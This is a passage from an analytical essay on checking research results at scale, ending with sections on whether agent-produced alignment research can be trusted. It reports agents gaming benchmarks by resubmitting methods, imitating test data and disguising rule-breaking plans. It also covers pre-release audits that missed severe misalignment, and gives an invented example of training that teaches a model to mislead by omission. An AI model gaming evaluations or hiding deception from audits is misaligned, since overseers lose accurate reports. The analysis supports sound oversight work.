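Targeting checks at the most widely used results works better in fields where a few results support many others than in long chains. When each result directly supports only the next one, targeting doesn't help much, and evenly spaced checks are the best choice.

### Gates and a shared record of checks

The decision gates that Celik and Al-Hashimi propose are a strict version of checking on demand. In the solvent example, a gate would sensibly go just before someone orders the distillation column. Measuring the boiling point again costs less than the column, and nobody has to check the boiling point if the project ends before that stage.

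Gates work within a project, but many of the people who rely on a result are outside it. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a public record of checks that researchers everywhere could add to. Scientists already check one another's claims when they cite a paper, teach it or use its methods, but most of what they find stays in private notes. The record would link each check to a specific claim in a specific version of a paper.

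Every entry would also rate the depth of the check on a scale from 0 to 7. Noting that a paper is relevant to some topic is level 0, checking one step or citation is level 2, and running the supplied code is level 4. Replication with new evidence is level 6, and successful use in later work is level 7. Without such a scale, twenty quick endorsements might seem to outweigh one thorough audit. Contributors would record their judgement before seeing anyone else's, so that early opinions don't influence later ones.

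The layer would also suggest what to check next. Zong and Zhang's priority score multiplies how well a checker fits the task, how uncertain the claim is, how much depends on it, how neglected it is, how independent the checker is and how much this kind of check would add. It divides the product by the expected cost. The independence term lowers the score of a checker who shares a laboratory, model or code with the people who made the claim, which would help with blind spots they have in common.

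Zong and Zhang haven't tested this design. Estimating all those terms for every claim could take a lot of effort. Because the score is a product, one badly estimated term can push an important claim far down the list. For instance, a popular result that many people have read but nobody has examined closely should count as neglected, so the layer would have to measure neglect by how closely each claim has been checked. Zong and Zhang also expect people to flood the record with weak papers, and would show "no qualified evaluation recorded" on anything that no expert has assessed.

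The layer would reduce wasted checking, but V would still depend on how many people take part. Reviewing already requires a lot of work in machine learning. Submissions to the main track of the NeurIPS conference rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers.

### Producing less, or waiting for a check

A group can also raise its checked share by lowering R. With 80 checks a month, it reaches the proven threshold of 6/7 if it produces no more than 93 results. That means giving up more than 900 results a month, most of them sound. If the people who check also supervise the agents, running fewer agents partly offsets this loss by giving them more time to check.

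Alternatively, the agents can keep working while the group holds back each result until somebody has checked it. This stops errors from being passed on, because no later work rests on unchecked results. But if the group holds back 920 results a month at an error rate of 5%, it delays about 874 sound results to keep out 46 wrong ones. Its lines of work also slow down, because agents can't build on a result that hasn't been checked. With 66 lines running in parallel, each would advance by about 1.2 results a month instead of 15.

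Checking a result only when someone wants to build on it, and holding it back until it passes, would take less work than checking every result. This works well if most results are never used.

Competition makes waiting harder. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2026) quotes, observes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions. His concern is secrecy over open questions, but the same race penalises a lab that holds back a finished result for months. Even if one lab waits, its researchers may still use unchecked results that other labs publish.

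### Is a checked proof enough if nobody understands it?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise, simplify and reuse its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. They argue that machine checking can't replace the process, because people's attention is limited no matter how many proofs a program accepts.

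Part of DeMillo and Lipton's case is about definitions. By Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2 for a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces. This is true of the solids Euler had in mind, but V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians argued for about a hundred years before they found the right definition of a polyhedron. DeMillo and Lipton think AI systems will write many definitions with gaps like this one, and the mistakes in the *Annals* statements suggest they are right to worry.

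They also ask how the checker itself can be checked. A false theorem in a shared library would let people prove anything from it, so a small defect could undermine all the work that depends on it, a danger they call "Single Point of Collapse". This concern has some basis. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* describes a kernel bug that let false proofs through, and someone combined it with an unrelated bug to fool a separate checker as well. But a badly chosen definition, which seems to be the more common fault, doesn't make the library inconsistent. It leads to theorems that are true but not about what was intended, and these harm only people who misread them.

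Some of their other arguments are weaker. They cite the withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts as evidence that the automated pipeline is fragile, but none of the three had a Lean proof. They say that readers must trust the AI model that wrote the proof, but the kernel checks the proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Their prediction that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems is hard to reconcile with 40 proofs out of 50 on the *Annals* set.

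Their main objection is about usefulness and would stand even if Lean were perfect. Mathematicians can learn from an unreadable proof that a theorem is true, but they gain no new technique or idea to use elsewhere.

Someone who uses a theorem as a premise only needs to know that it is true. If the statements were right, unsound results would not multiply just because nobody understood the proofs. But readers used to check statements while they read proofs. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that understanding came as a by-product when people had to read a proof to confirm it. Kallel and El Louadi add that a reader who followed the argument also noticed whether the statement made sense. That check is lost when a program takes over the proof, and many of the errors are now in the statements.

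Supporters of formal proof reply that it can help people understand mathematics. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls a formal proof "a navigable map" in his slides *Lean*, because a reader can click on any definition and trace any dependency. He gives the example of Tao, who found a small error in one of his own papers when a step failed to check in Lean. Tao had assumed that a number was greater than 2, but the argument was valid only if it was greater than 3.

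This reply is convincing for mathlib, which many people have edited to make it readable and reusable, but less so for a project with thousands of machine-written declarations that nobody has read. Kallel and El Louadi think the 1979 paper was right that unread proofs don't earn belief, but wrong to conclude that machine checking was futile.

DeMillo and Lipton want AI companies to slow down, choose one interesting theorem and send someone who can present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, defend the definitions and answer questions. The society accepts nearly all reasonable proposals for talks, so acceptance is not a check of correctness. But every result would need a person who understands it, so the number of such people would limit output. If a lab has ten mathematicians and each needs a month to master one proof, it can present ten results a month, however many its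 agents produce.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that universities and funders may decide they no longer need to pay for human understanding once machines can generate and verify proofs. If they do, fewer people will be able to tell whether a formal statement means what it should.

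## What if the unchecked results are alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Developers rely on it when they decide whether a model is safe to release, so a mistake can do more than waste other researchers' time. AI companies have begun to give some of this work to agents. The case for worrying about that has four premises:

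1. Many claims about alignment have no cheap, decisive check.
2. Agents will multiply alignment results as they multiply other results.
3. Developers will use methods that rest on those results to train and evaluate the next models.
4. Some of the errors will show only after a model is in use.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make this case in detail in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They set aside deliberate sabotage by AI systems and argue that AI agents can still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

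### Why alignment claims are hard to check

Developers can test a model's mathematical ability on mathematics problems, but nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would cause serious harm by giving it the chance to. Researchers instead test something related, such as whether the model lies in made-up scenarios, and then judge how much the result shows about the risk of harm. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways.

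Other sciences have recovered from poor judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on correcting its mistakes this way, because a mistake may be exposed by the release of a dangerous model.

The strongest objection is that this describes only part of the field. Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a score improved, and "normal science" by experiments and mathematics. For "conceptual research" they have neither and can only think hard about the argument, a method that has worked less well in philosophy and futurism than experiments have in physics. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment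 research under normal science and expects people to evaluate it fairly well.

Some readers of the essay replied that normal science needs conceptual judgement too. A laboratory can repeat a measurement many times without noticing that it is measuring the wrong thing. They also pointed out that people can usually confirm a flaw an AI system finds in a paper, but can't confirm its claim that the paper has none. This is a serious problem for alignment because many safety claims are claims that something is absent.

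How much checking is possible depends on the kind of claim. The last two columns of this table are rough judgements made for this reference, not measurements.

| Kind of work | Step check | End-to-end check | Checked share (c) | Checking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured interventions, such as a training method that makes a model flatter people less | Read the code and rerun the training | Test the model on a benchmark the agent never saw | Near 1 for the score | Hours or days |
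| Evaluations, such as an audit for deception | Read the scenarios and grading rules | Run the audit on models with planted flaws, or compare it with behaviour in use | Low | Weeks for planted flaws, months for behaviour in use |
| Interpretability claims, about what happens inside a model | Rerun the analysis | Change the internal signal and see whether behaviour changes as predicted | Moderate for "this signal matters", near 0 for "nothing else does" | Days, or indefinite |
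| Conceptual arguments, such as a case that a model is too weak to be dangerous | Have an expert read the argument | Usually none before the event | Near 0 | Months for a careful reading |

With an error rate of 5%, the formula for long chains implies that about 6% of new results are unsound if people check nine in ten from end to end, and 51% if they check one in twenty.

Researchers can test some interpretability claims by intervening on a model. For example, earlier work traced a model's refusals to a single direction in its internal activity, and editing that direction changes how often the model refuses. But this experiment can't show that the model has no other mechanism for refusing.

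A review by METR (2026) shows how slowly people check conceptual arguments. Anthropic's February risk report discussed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR published its outside assessment of that discussion, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on 8 May. The reviewers objected that the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. They also questioned the use of a staff survey, since people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Both documents cover only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had already built Claude Mythos Preview by the time the review came out.

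### Ten failures out of ten

The best evidence that agents can do useful alignment work comes from interventions whose effects were measured. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) with little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) applied agents to supervising models smarter than their supervisors.

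The largest study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known alignment problems, including deception, jailbreaks and made-up facts. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

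A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

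They then tested the leading method for each problem on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents succeeded in the sense that all ten methods beat the untrained model, but that doesn't mean the problems went away. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, but in two later comparisons on flattery the full system closed only 23% and 29%.

The improvement mostly carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. It also showed up in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody had used the Petri results to choose a method, so they are a fairly good end-to-end check of whether the training changed the model's behaviour.

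The methods had to work right after a short training run, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They measured general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. The study didn't cover problems that have no benchmark.

The best score also overstates how good the method is, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. This bias affects the comparison with 28 human researchers, whose ideas the agents beat after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had one attempt each and couldn't revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct one.

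Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that agents proposed, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others imitated the benchmark in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 methods was reported as a winner. But Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so 2.4% is probably a lower limit if the model tends to miss some of its own cheating.

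The methods were also less varied than their number suggests. In the work on flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and in the work on power seeking, 95% used the same broad family of techniques. If that family has a hidden weakness, dozens of apparently separate successes share it.

### How much alignment work will agents add?

Agents can produce many results of this kind cheaply. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. They say agents produce far more methods than a person could rerun to inspect. Even reading about each of the 1,601 methods for an hour would take one person about 40 working weeks.

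The companies' figures for AI research as a whole show a similar trend. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

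AI also helped to check the 26% figure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how people and agents carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) doesn't use the same scale. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

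Both companies describe people as a limit on this work. Anthropic found that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

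Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that people can look at very little of this activity. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. The system checks for dangerous behaviour, not wrong results, so this ratio isn't an estimate of c.

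Alignment results may not multiply as fast as others. In a sample week in July, safety work used only about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when failures appear only during tasks that last for days, since agents could no longer try hundreds of ideas.

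Agents may therefore add mostly the results that are easiest to check. Their successes elsewhere fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent AI-enabled discoveries are in areas where verification is relatively fast. This is partly reassuring because c can stay high for such work. But hundreds of new training methods would still depend on a few benchmarks and would add no evidence that those benchmarks measure the right thing.

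### Do new models depend on this work?

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps align the next and assess whether it is safe. If developers release the new model based on that assessment, it helps assess its own successor. An error in one generation's methods could carry over to every later generation.

Anthropic has tried automating one step of alignment research. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. That version had received initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

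This supports the premise less than it may seem to. The agent's version was an experiment, while the model customers received went through Anthropic's full alignment training. OpenAI also says people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. There is no public evidence that a company has released a model whose safety depends mainly on unchecked work by agents.

People can also depend on unchecked results less directly. Agents already write test scenarios, monitor other models and help interpret results, and each task involves small choices about what to look for. A person who approves a release based on a summary of that work relies on those choices without seeing most of them.

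### Will errors show before release?

Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models is the strongest evidence that some errors won't be caught before release. Anthropic says that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution, but still finds it hard to identify the most concerning behaviour before release.

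The case also supports the objection that use by customers and staff is a slow end-to-end check that can correct errors, as long as their consequences aren't too serious. Anthropic noticed the problem, studied it and changed its tests, as engineers do after other failures. It also found that biased reasoning, one contributing factor, had decreased across its models over time.

Carlsmith replies that this condition may fail. Developers can try again if a mistake ruins a training run meant to make a model more capable, but they might not get another chance if it hides a critical flaw in the argument that a powerful model is safe. The weight of this concern depends on how much harm a model could do before anyone stopped it, which is a separate question from how often alignment research is wrong.

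### One flawed audit

Suppose an agent writes an automated audit that counts how often a model deceives people. The audit detects false statements but misses answers that mislead by leaving something out. The model makes false statements in 8% of conversations and misleads by omission in another 2%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

A second agent uses the audit to develop a training method. Because the only reward is for passing the audit, the method removes most false statements but teaches the model to leave things out more often. A third agent tries 150 variations of the method and keeps the one with the best audit score.

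| Stage | Unchecked depth | False statements | Misleading omissions | Rate the audit reports | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 8% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| New training method | 1 | 1% | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| Best of 150 variations | 2 | 0.2% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 7.7% |

In the last study, deception appears to fall by a further 80%, but the true rate goes up. A fourth agent then trains a fast detector on the audit's verdicts about the final model, so that the company can monitor every conversation. The detector agrees with the audit 98% of the time. The safety assessment cites the training method, the improved variation and the detector as three pieces of evidence.

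Step checks would pass all the later studies, just as they would pass the solvent's cost estimate, and the true rate would stay at 7.7%. One end-to-end check at the start would have found the problem. For this check, researchers could train a small model to mislead by omission and see whether the audit notices. If they run it only after the fourth study, they have to repeat the three studies that depend on the audit.

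Petri was a useful check on the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' main experiments because no agent was trying to improve the Petri score. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the agent optimised that score, so it could no longer serve as an independent check. Their results also suggest that relying on one measure is risky, because when agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

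More studies would not help if they share the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion, but if all ten depend on one theory that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%.

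### The case for optimism

Carlsmith is hopeful that agents can work first on the parts of alignment that people can measure, and so improve the tools for checking the rest. For example, researchers could train a model on problems they can evaluate and test whether its good behaviour carries over to harder ones that they can still evaluate. If it does, they have some reason to trust the model on problems slightly too hard for them to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that such a test is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Even so, running the test is better than simply trusting the model's answers.

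AI can also help people check results. One approach splits a hard question into easier parts, and another has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Neither yet solves the problem of combining pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. People would have fewer papers to read, and another agent could score the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.

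Researchers can test these approaches before depending on them. They could give agents finished research projects too recent to be in the agents' training data, or have one team hide errors in a set of papers and ask another to find them. Such experiments would help measure e and the detection rate for alignment work, since there are almost no figures for either.

Holding results back until somebody has checked them may be easier in alignment than in open science. An unchecked training method does little harm until a company uses it on a model it plans to deploy, so the company can require checks before each release. Suppose a group produces 1,000 alignment results a month, releases a model every four months and uses 40 of the 4,000 results in the model's training or safety assessment. If it can do 80 checks a month, it has 320 for those 40 results, or eight for each. That could be enough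 for several independent end-to-end checks of a training method, but for a conceptual argument it might only mean that eight experts read the same reasoning.

A gate also works only if the company is willing to stop there. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI systems might seem fine at first and make people complacent, leaving little margin for error if something later goes wrong. A company could reduce this risk by occasionally planting a known error in the work that reaches the gate and recording whether the reviewers find it.
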